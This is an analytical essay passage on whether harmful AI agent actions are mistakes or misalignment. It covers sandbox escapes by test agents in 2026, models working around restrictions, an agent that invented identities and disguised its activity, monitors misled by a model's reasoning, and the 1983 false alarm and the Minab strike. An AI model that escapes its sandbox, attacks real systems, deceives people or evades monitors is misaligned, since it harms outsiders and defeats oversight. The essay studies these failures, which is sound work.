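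OpenAI's alternative is a shield, a separate check that an action must pass before the system carries it out. A second AI agent reviews each request to leave the sandbox, considering what the user wants and how much damage the action could do. It approved 713 of the 720 requests. After the seven refusals, the coding agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

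The shield slows the agent somewhat. In tests with invented cases of overeager behaviour, including irreversible operations, it stopped 90.3 percent. It does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox, and testers misled it into approving commands. It may also lack the same information as the coding agent. If it reads that a disk belongs to staging, it has no more reason than the agent to block the deletion, unless it looks up the disk or refuses irreversible deletions by default.

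OpenAI also changed Codex to verify the target of a deletion command before running it, according to a briefing by Renascence that cites the news site The Decoder. This check adds little overhead and directly addresses the $HOME error. It would be less useful when a command contains a valid path to the wrong database.

**Recoverable deletion** helps even when nobody knows the missing fact beforehand. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to the command the agent had used (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups. Everything customers delete is now stored for two more days, including data they may have good reason to want gone immediately. Somebody still has to notice the deletion within 48 hours, and the live service fails until they restore the disk.

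A delay at a hosting company does not protect files on a laptop or a company's own server, where a separate backup may be the only way to recover them. Kudish had backups and recovered. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release. Months of work were lost, and the show could not air.

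## Test agents that acted on real websites in 2026

The owners of the deleted databases had little evidence of what the agents had known except what the agents wrote afterwards. Organisations that test AI models can find this out more easily, because they keep full transcripts and can rerun a model from any point in one. In 2026, agents working on tests attacked or misused real websites, and it was often unclear whether an agent thought the site was part of a simulation or knew that it was exceeding its task.

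Most of these agents were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a mock computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Because their task was to attack computers, it is harder than usual to tell a mistake from misalignment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had detected and contained an AI agent inside its systems. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the models had left an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's live database while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. They took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

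The PocketOS agent finished its deletion before anyone could have stepped in. In this case, people had days to intervene, but nobody was watching the test as it ran. OpenAI later revealed that its agents had collaborated on planning the attack in early May. According to a Washington Post report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, OpenAI staff did not notice for weeks what their models had done. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, call the breach a "serious and costly attack", though less severe than a plane crash.

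Ignorance doesn't explain the escape itself well. IST notes that earlier OpenAI models had met the same barrier and given up. The newer models still may not have understood that Hugging Face's servers were real and outside the exercise. In a related but clearer case inside OpenAI, a model explicitly told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, spent about an hour getting out of its sandbox so that it could post them publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Like the Replit agent during Lemkin's freeze, it broke a rule it had been given.

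Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. It reports that none of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but that a version of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38 percent of runs. Researchers had deliberately trained that version on tasks that encourage reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score instead of doing it as intended. So training alone can lead a model to carry out such an attack, although the result is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's models.

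### Anthropic's first explanation

The Hugging Face news led Anthropic to search the transcripts of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but neither it nor the outside firm that built the tests knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

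Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but it had already run on 15 outside systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

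In August Anthropic found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its target, which made its task impossible. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the session going. It eventually broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

Detection was slow in every case. The fourth incident happened in January, and the earliest of the other three happened in April. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed nothing.

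Anthropic at first judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they encountered were simulated. On this account, the models caused harm by mistake, as the power grid agent did, and someone could have checked the network connection and told them the systems were real.

Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It had relied too heavily, it wrote, on what Claude said it believed.

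### Giving the model the missing fact

Anthropic's researchers directly tested whether knowing the missing fact would have changed what the models did. They went back to a point shortly before a harmful action, edited the transcript to make the truth plainer, and let the model continue from there many times.

Mythos 5 did badly on this test. When it was about to commit to the malicious package, it acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 11 percent of reruns without signs that it was, and in about 88 percent with them. It went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns either way. Only a flat statement that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22 percent of reruns.

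The other two models responded differently:

| Model | How it described its target | After signs that it was wrong | After an explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Expressed more doubt but acted about as often | Never uploaded by the original route |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | Stopped in 5.5 percent of reruns | Always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Acted in 23 percent of reruns, down from 69 | Always stopped |

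Opus 4.7 came closest to making an honest mistake. It knew the company was real, so telling it more about this made no difference. But it thought it had permission to attack, and it mostly held back when a notice forbade access. However, it rarely considered whether it had permission, and when researchers asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

The internal research model was more careful, reasoning for about 50,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) about whether its surroundings were real before reaching the wrong answer. When researchers reran it with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its original target. The pressure to finish seems to have contributed as much to the harm here as the false belief did.

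In addition to the reruns, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. The model was capable of reading the signs correctly, but its earlier commitment to the plan seems to have distorted how it read them.

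In the transcript, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it estimated 5 percent. A 5 percent chance of attacking strangers is high enough to justify stopping to check, but the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent.

Anthropic now describes the behaviour as two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, which favours whatever conclusion lets the model continue, and recklessness. It found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done, and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The harm had both an extrinsic cause, since Anthropic had given the model a false fact, and an intrinsic one, since the model resisted correcting it.

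### Why a model's own account proves little

A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence of what it believed, because a model doesn't write down everything that influences it. Its answers to questions also depend on who it thinks will read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 percent of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27 percent when researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read.

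Misleading reasoning can fool an overseer too. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript past one of its AI monitors, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. The agent's repeated remarks about a simulation had led the monitor to conclude that nothing was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

A probe of the kind Shah and colleagues propose might get round this problem. Anthropic tried something similar, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool produced a signal that they were real. The tool's output is sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Nobody yet has a reliable probe, which would settle many of these arguments.

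Models may also mistake real websites for simulations. Much of their training takes place in mock websites and applications, and Anthropic thinks this may bias its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Shah and colleagues would count such a false belief as misalignment, because it comes from training.

The same habit makes the problem harder to measure. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were fake. These results therefore don't show whether the newer models would behave well on the real internet or attack it whenever they mistook it for a test.

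Anthropic could not trace the bias to a single cause, but it now calls it a mistake to have left out exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on these exercises. Employees found the version without them more usable, and the company released it. Safety tests had shown a small decline in that version, within the normal variation between training runs. Later experiments suggested that more training of this kind reduces biased reasoning.

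### Fake identities in a British government test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models before and after release. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

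AISI has found no real-world harm from the activity, though it says some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. It attributes this more to human vigilance than to any technical barrier. The activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

It is harder to judge whether these agents were mistaken than it was in Anthropic's tests. AISI had given them internet access on purpose, so no hidden fault put them in touch with real people. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed, so missing information may not explain their behavior.

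The cover-up is the strongest sign that the agent knew its actions were real. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It evidently expected people to object. But it might also have hidden its activity if it thought it was playing a hacker in a fictional exercise. AISI calls its evidence mixed and says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

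Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objects to saying that such systems "go rogue". *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents in the Anthropic incidents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". This is partly right, since people had told them to hack something, but it fits the British test less well, because nobody asked the agent to deceive a volunteer. Seth's worry that the phrase hides human responsibility is still reasonable, because AISI opened the internet connection, switched off the developers' safety filters, did not monitor the test live and gave no instruction against manipulating people.

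### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, covers more ordinary work than its previous disclosure. It describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the summer's break-ins.

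The best-known case took place on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

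This looks more like a mistake than the other cases do. The model had instructions to try things on web pages, and a form that invites tips is an obvious thing to try. It may have failed to account for the possibility that someone might read what it sent. Anyone reviewing the list of pages beforehand could have removed the police site, but random selection made such a review unlikely. However, the model had access to the page's content, which was about murder victims. If it could tell that the form was real but gave that no weight, more information would not have helped.

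Ignorance explains even less of the rest of the behaviour. Anthropic calls most of what it found "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent has to detect a restriction in some sense to work around it, but it may not understand that somebody wanted the restriction there. Working around a tool's size limit could be a mistake, since the limit can look like a technical nuisance. A demand for payment is hard to read as anything except a condition of entry, so working around it could be misalignment.

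### What the incident counts include

These episodes cannot be used to calculate a rate of AI mistakes, partly because people count them in different units. AISI's 19 actions came from ten runs, and most were part of one agent's sustained effort. The AI Incident Database records all 19 as a single incident.

The most careful catalogue of agent incidents, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, covers deliberate conduct. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each for deception and overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task). Twenty-five cases involve both, and in five the agent's steps could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

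The catalogue excludes honest mistakes, such as an agent wiping the wrong disk, no matter how much damage they cause. It therefore can't be used to tell whether mistakes are more or less common than misalignment.

METR's 44 cases are also a selected sample. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating, and two from companies that reported them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic may account for so many because it publishes more than its competitors. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

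### The case for outside investigators

METR argues that independent experts should investigate the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that it wants them to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants them to find out whether the behaviour can be traced to particular parts of the model's training. The findings would help determine whether an incident was a mistake, because a cause in the training points to an intrinsic reason and a cause in the test set-up to an extrinsic one.

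Anthropic's change of mind is a good argument for METR's proposal. The company worked quickly and accepted the explanation that mostly blamed its test set-up, which is easier to repair than a model. It deserves credit for publicly correcting this and disclosing the training decision. But outsiders reading the July account could not check it, because the experiments that overturned it required access to the models.

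Outside access is still limited and voluntary. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate the four break-ins, with access to transcripts and staff. At OpenAI, METR agreed to a brief review of specific questions, which it distinguished from a root-cause investigation. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their analysis in late August. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

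Arnold and Llerena want a federal body with the expertise to investigate serious AI incidents and the power to compel documents and testimony. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face breach did so with OpenAI's consent. Access would let others investigate, but it wouldn't guarantee an answer, since Anthropic had all the access it wanted and still found no single cause.

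## Military systems: the 1983 Soviet false alarm and the 2026 strike on Minab

Outsiders can learn even less about military accidents, although Shah and colleagues think military use is one of the two settings where AI mistakes could do severe harm. The Soviet Union kept its nuclear false alarm of 26 September 1983 secret, and it became public only in the 1990s. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its investigation of the February strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

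### Five missiles that did not exist

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow where officers used satellites to watch American missile fields. The screens showed one intercontinental missile launch, then four more within minutes, and the computer rated the warning's reliability as high. Relations between the superpowers were already tense. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

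The satellites were designed to detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles. They viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle so that the exhaust would stand out against black space instead of the bright Earth. That night, just after the autumn equinox, the Sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The software mistook the reflections for exhaust. The designers could have predicted this alignment, but they had not allowed for it. Engineers later changed the system to check its readings against those of a satellite in a different orbit.

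The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, an engineer who knew the system well, reported a false alarm. He later gave several reasons: his training had taught him that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, the system was new and he did not fully trust it, and the signal had passed some 30 layers of checks suspiciously fast. Ground radar also showed nothing, though it could not have detected real missiles until they rose above the horizon. Petrov said afterwards that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

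Petrov didn't know about the sunlight either. He knew how a nuclear war would probably begin, and five missiles did not fit. The software had no such knowledge, and its reliability rating described how well the signal matched a launch, which is different from how likely a launch was. A rough calculation shows the difference:

odds of attack after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)

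Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, the satellites never miss one, and they give a false alarm on one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the odds of a real attack are then only about 1 to 100. If one attack in 20 would start with so few missiles, while false alarms usually look small, the odds fall to roughly 1 to 2,000. These numbers are invented, and an attack may have been much more likely than this in September 1983.

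### How much Petrov decided

The job of Petrov, often called the man who saved the world, was to report to his superiors. He could not launch anything himself, and the decision to retaliate belonged to the Soviet leadership.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, doubts that a satellite warning alone would have led to a launch, because Soviet commanders would have waited for radar to confirm it. Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar argument in 2006, although it had an obvious interest in making the system look safe. But Bruce Blair, an American scholar of nuclear command and former missile launch officer, thought that leaders who had been told an attack was under way and had only minutes to decide might well have ordered retaliation.

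Podvig's argument seems stronger on procedure, since the radars would have shown no missiles. But nobody can say how well frightened leaders would have followed that procedure. Petrov spared them a decision they might have got wrong, though he probably did not prevent a war that was otherwise certain.

### The school in the target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The data still labelled the school as a military target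 because the building had once belonged to the naval base next door.

Anyone who looked could have seen that this had changed. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base. Satellite images showed new public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

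One American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, but in a software tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine complained that they had kept revalidating it as a legitimate target and asked what procedure analysts have for reporting such doubts (Kaine, 2026). The Babcock & Wilcox engineers who foresaw the accident at Three Mile Island had similar trouble getting a warning to the people who needed it.

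Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that, according to CNN's sources, databases also contained more general warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. The sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform officers use to develop targets. These sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their claims.

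Once the attack began, there was almost no time to stop the first strikes. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, found that the first nine strikes on the area landed within a minute and a half and that the school was the fourth building hit. More strikes followed hours later, and the group argues that American forces could have reconsidered before then because Iranian media had already reported that a school had been hit.

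### What Maven and Claude did

The American military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets and helps staff rank them. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The Pentagon made Maven a formal long-term programme in March, within weeks of the strike on the school. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

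None of this establishes that Maven picked the school. Albergotti's sources say that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, and that the Minab compound would have come from a list that people had compiled over decades. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. In 1999, before such systems existed, old maps and poor intelligence work led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people.

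Other officials partly blame AI. In September Bloomberg News reported that officials described a "cascade of preventable failures", including gaps in the information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. The public evidence is inconclusive, but the site might have come from the old list and still have gone through Maven, which could have ranked it highly without any data showing that it was a school.

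The role of Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven at the time, is even less clear. The New York Times reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets, and Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder, however, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

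### The missing official account

Military analysts finished the first two stages of their damage assessment within a week. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the DIA usually reviews all the relevant intelligence. One American official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Other sources blamed fear of embarrassment, because a similar DIA review in 2025 had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. The agency's director later lost his job. The investigating officer submitted a report in April, but Central Command was still holding it in July. The same American official said the delay was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years.

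In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. American officials say they would never deliberately target a school.

The Minab strike counts as an accident in the sense used here if nobody meant to hit a school, but calling it an accident does not excuse anyone who ignored a warning. It counts as an AI mistake only if an AI system's output helped cause it, which nobody has shown.

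### Automation bias and the time to check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports instead of checking it. People may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). In a simulated flight task, participants with an automated aid missed about 41 percent of the events the aid failed to flag, while participants without one missed about 3 percent of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, people followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

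The participants were students, but trained soldiers have made similar errors. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide.

Experience with AI may reduce over-reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to over-rely on it, and those who knew a lot were less prone. Petrov fits this pattern, since he knew enough about the warning system to doubt it.

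Minab does not fit the usual account of automation bias well. People had failed to update an old label, and the automated alerts correctly warned that the data was old. If CNN's sources are correct, the commanders overrode warnings they should have heeded. Letting people overrule software worked in 1983, but that alone would not have saved the school.

Speed explains more, because reviewers have less time for each target as the number of targets grows. Suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours a day, for a total of 14,400 minutes. They can spend 144 minutes on each target if there are 100 a day, but just over 14 if there are 1,000. Haste also raises c, the cost of checking in the rule for deciding when to check, because every check delays other strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor quotes, says the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many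 high-value targets as possible.

More strikes also mean more errors from target records that were already wrong. If one record in 1,000 is badly wrong, 13,500 strikes would include 13 or 14 such errors even if AI added none.

AI might also have caught this error. Albergotti argues that an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have prevented the strike, and some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps. This is a good idea because checking even thousands of targets would take little effort. But somebody has to act on what the software finds, and the existing alerts did not stop the commanders.

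### Why one error stopped and the other passed

Petrov had information that did not come from the satellites, and the radars could soon provide more. At Minab, the reviewers seem to have worked largely from the same outdated record. Several approvals based on one record provide little more assurance than one approval, for the same reason that a second team with the same list of reactions would not have corrected the Bravo forecast. The military has an optional process, target vetting, that checks the underlying intelligence. It is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab.

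The Soviet alarm was also more likely to draw scrutiny than the Minab target. An alarm about nuclear war demands attention, and five missiles was an oddly small number for a nuclear attack. The school was one of a thousand entries and had an ordinary military label. The only reason to check it again was a warning about old data, and such warnings may have been common. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

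Petrov's success is also a risky model to copy. An officer who distrusts warnings would dismiss a real attack too, and so far this approach has been tested only by false alarms. It worked in 1983 partly because waiting a few minutes for the radars was far less dangerous than starting a war by mistake.

### Competition and poorly informed systems

Armed forces may deploy a system even when they know it lacks important information. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, warned in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that the pursuit of military superiority leads countries to adopt complex technologies before they understand them, and that the resulting accidents can harm everyone. Suppose two rivals would both be safer if each spent another year testing. If one tests while the other deploys, the careful side falls behind, so both deploy early. Better knowledge of the system's faults doesn't remove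 this structural risk, because each side fears its rival more than it fears the faults.

The false alarm supports the argument fairly well. Missiles could travel between the superpowers in about half an hour, so each side badly wanted early warning. The Soviet satellites had gone on combat duty only the year before, when Petrov still considered them unreliable.

The Minab strike is weaker evidence that pressure from a rival causes such accidents. Iran was not pushing the United States to choose targets faster before the war began. According to Bloomberg's sources, Trump pressed for an overwhelming opening assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. The old database had also been neglected for years. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Maven programme, says that targeting declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism.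 An armed force with no serious rival could have made the same error.

Attackers also have an incentive to be careful, because a missile that hits a school might have destroyed a military target instead. The incentive is weak, though, because attackers bear so little of the harm.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either statement.

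These promises rule out a machine that launches missiles without human approval. They are political commitments with no means of verification, and the one between the United States and China covers only the decision to launch, so either country could use AI to detect an attack, summarise the evidence or recommend a response. In 1983 people already controlled the decision, and the danger was that they would act on a false report of five missiles.

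The 2022 wording is better because it covers the information that reaches a leader. But it does not specify how much time people must have, or require them to have a source of information independent of the machine. People apparently approved the target at Minab, and one more approval based on the same record probably would not have helped.

US warning procedures include a more specific safeguard, known as dual phenomenology. Officers look for agreement between two kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and ground radar, before they treat an attack as confirmed. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from an infrared sensor, but it does not produce a radar echo. Neither the 2022 statement nor the 2024 one includes a call for any country to adopt this rule.

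## Inventions whose danger the inventor does not see

Soviet officers could check a missile warning against radar because they knew what an attack would look like, but people may not know what to look for with a new invention. In 2020 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described such a case in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*.

A user asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The generator works, and the user shares the plans online. But the design is easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have said so if asked, but the user never thought to ask. With the plans in wide use, somebody will eventually discover how to convert the generator, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

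### The argument in steps

Wentworth's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People want powerful AI mainly for problems that are too complicated for them to think through.
2. On those problems they cannot foresee every consequence of a solution, so they don't know which safety questions to ask.
3. A system that only answers questions has no reason to mention a danger that nobody asks about.
4. Sooner or later it will hand over a dangerous design without a warning, and nobody can take a design back once it is public.

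He concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. He compares such a system to an ordinary table saw, whose users have to get safety right every time. Some saws stop the blade when it touches skin, which protects even a careless user, and their designers have to get safety right only once.

A human inventor could publish the same generator after years of work, so the problem is older than AI. AI makes the problem worse if its designs are much harder for people to understand.

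Two years later, Wentworth extended the argument in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022) to an overseer who can read everything an AI system thinks. He compares humanity to the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building nearby and gave the plant little thought. An AI system might likewise kill people as a side effect of a large project. The overseer would find no thought about killing anyone, and would have to predict the deaths without the system's help.

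Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, citing Wentworth, concede that "informed oversight", their name for knowing everything the system knows, fails when the system does not know about a side effect. Their example is a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like ice-nine, a form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches.

The model that designed the generator could have stated the danger, so its silence might count as misalignment under DeepMind's test of intrinsic reasons. The compound is a clearer case of a mistake. In a comment on the 2022 post, leogao also distinguished an AI system that could have worked out the harm but was negligent from one that would have missed it despite its best effort.

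| What the AI system could know | Example | Does asking it help? |
|---|---|---|
| It can state the danger | The fusion generator | Yes, if somebody asks |
| It could work out the danger but hasn't tried | A builder who never looks at the plants on the site | Yes, if the question makes it investigate |
| Nobody could work out the danger from existing knowledge | A compound like ice-nine | No, somebody has to run an experiment |

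### Would a more capable AI give a warning?

Shah and colleagues expect much of the reduction in mistakes to come from better capabilities. Donald Hobson, another commenter, similarly argued that a superhuman system would be very good at tracking the consequences of its actions and would almost certainly notice if they included human extinction. Wentworth replied with the phrase "lazy data structures", a programming technique in which a computer calculates a value only when it is needed. Hobson answered that the system would have to calculate how extinction affected its goals before it could disregard it.

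Hobson's reply is fairly convincing for an event as large as extinction, which would disrupt almost any plan, but less so for the generator. A system whose task ends when the generator's plans are finished gains nothing by working out what a stranger might do with them five years later.

A commenter called Buck suggested asking the AI system, every five minutes if necessary, whether people will be happy with the outcome of its plan. Wentworth gave three reasons to doubt that this would work. Organisations might not bother to ask. Nobody knows how to train a system to give answers based on its own model of the world, instead of text that merely sounds like an answer. And people may be happy with the outcome only because they will never notice its worst effects.

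William_S questioned Wentworth's second reason, asking how developers could get a generator that works if they can't get a true answer about whether people will be happy. Ramana Kumar answered that power output is easy to measure, so developers can train a system on it. No instrument measures whether people will be happy with everything the generator leads to. This seems to be the strongest part of the case, because it gives a reason why the ability to invent would improve faster than the ability to foresee harm. Thomas Midgley could show in one lecture that his CFC refrigerant was neither toxic nor flammable, but scientists took more than forty years to find out what it did to the ozone layer.

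Another weakness of a pure text predictor is that it learns from what people publish, and people who see that an invention is dangerous may not publish it. A commenter on the 2020 post illustrated this with invented figures. If 99 percent of the people capable of inventing the generator notice that it could be a bomb and keep quiet, while the other 1 percent miss the danger and publish, then a model that imitates published writing will imitate the people who missed the danger.

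Developers now train their models to consider harm as well as to predict text, and a current assistant would probably mention bombs if someone asked it for a fusion device. Another commenter proposed requiring this, under the name "consent-based helpfulness". Before handing over the plans, the system would have to believe that the user wants them and understands what they imply. It would keep talking with the user until they understood and accepted the consequences for society. This would work well for the fusion generator but not for ice-nine, because the system can only explain consequences it has worked out.

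One commenter objected that Wentworth's claim of inevitable disaster was too strong, since accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learn how accidents happen. Wentworth's example was an aircraft with identical levers for the flaps and landing gear, placed side by side. Pilots kept retracting the gear when landing, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the gear lever. The objector could fairly cite the same story as evidence that people fix such problems.

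Suppose the world produces 1,000 powerful inventions in a decade and people overlook a catastrophic danger in one of them. If the number of inventions per decade stays the same and people halve the rate of such oversights every decade, the expected number over all time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2. But if AI also doubles the number of inventions every decade, the two changes cancel out, and the expected number stays at one catastrophe per decade indefinitely. People also have to survive an accident to learn from it. The pilots could try again with a better lever, but that may not be possible after a single release of something like ice-nine.

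### A second AI that looks for dangers

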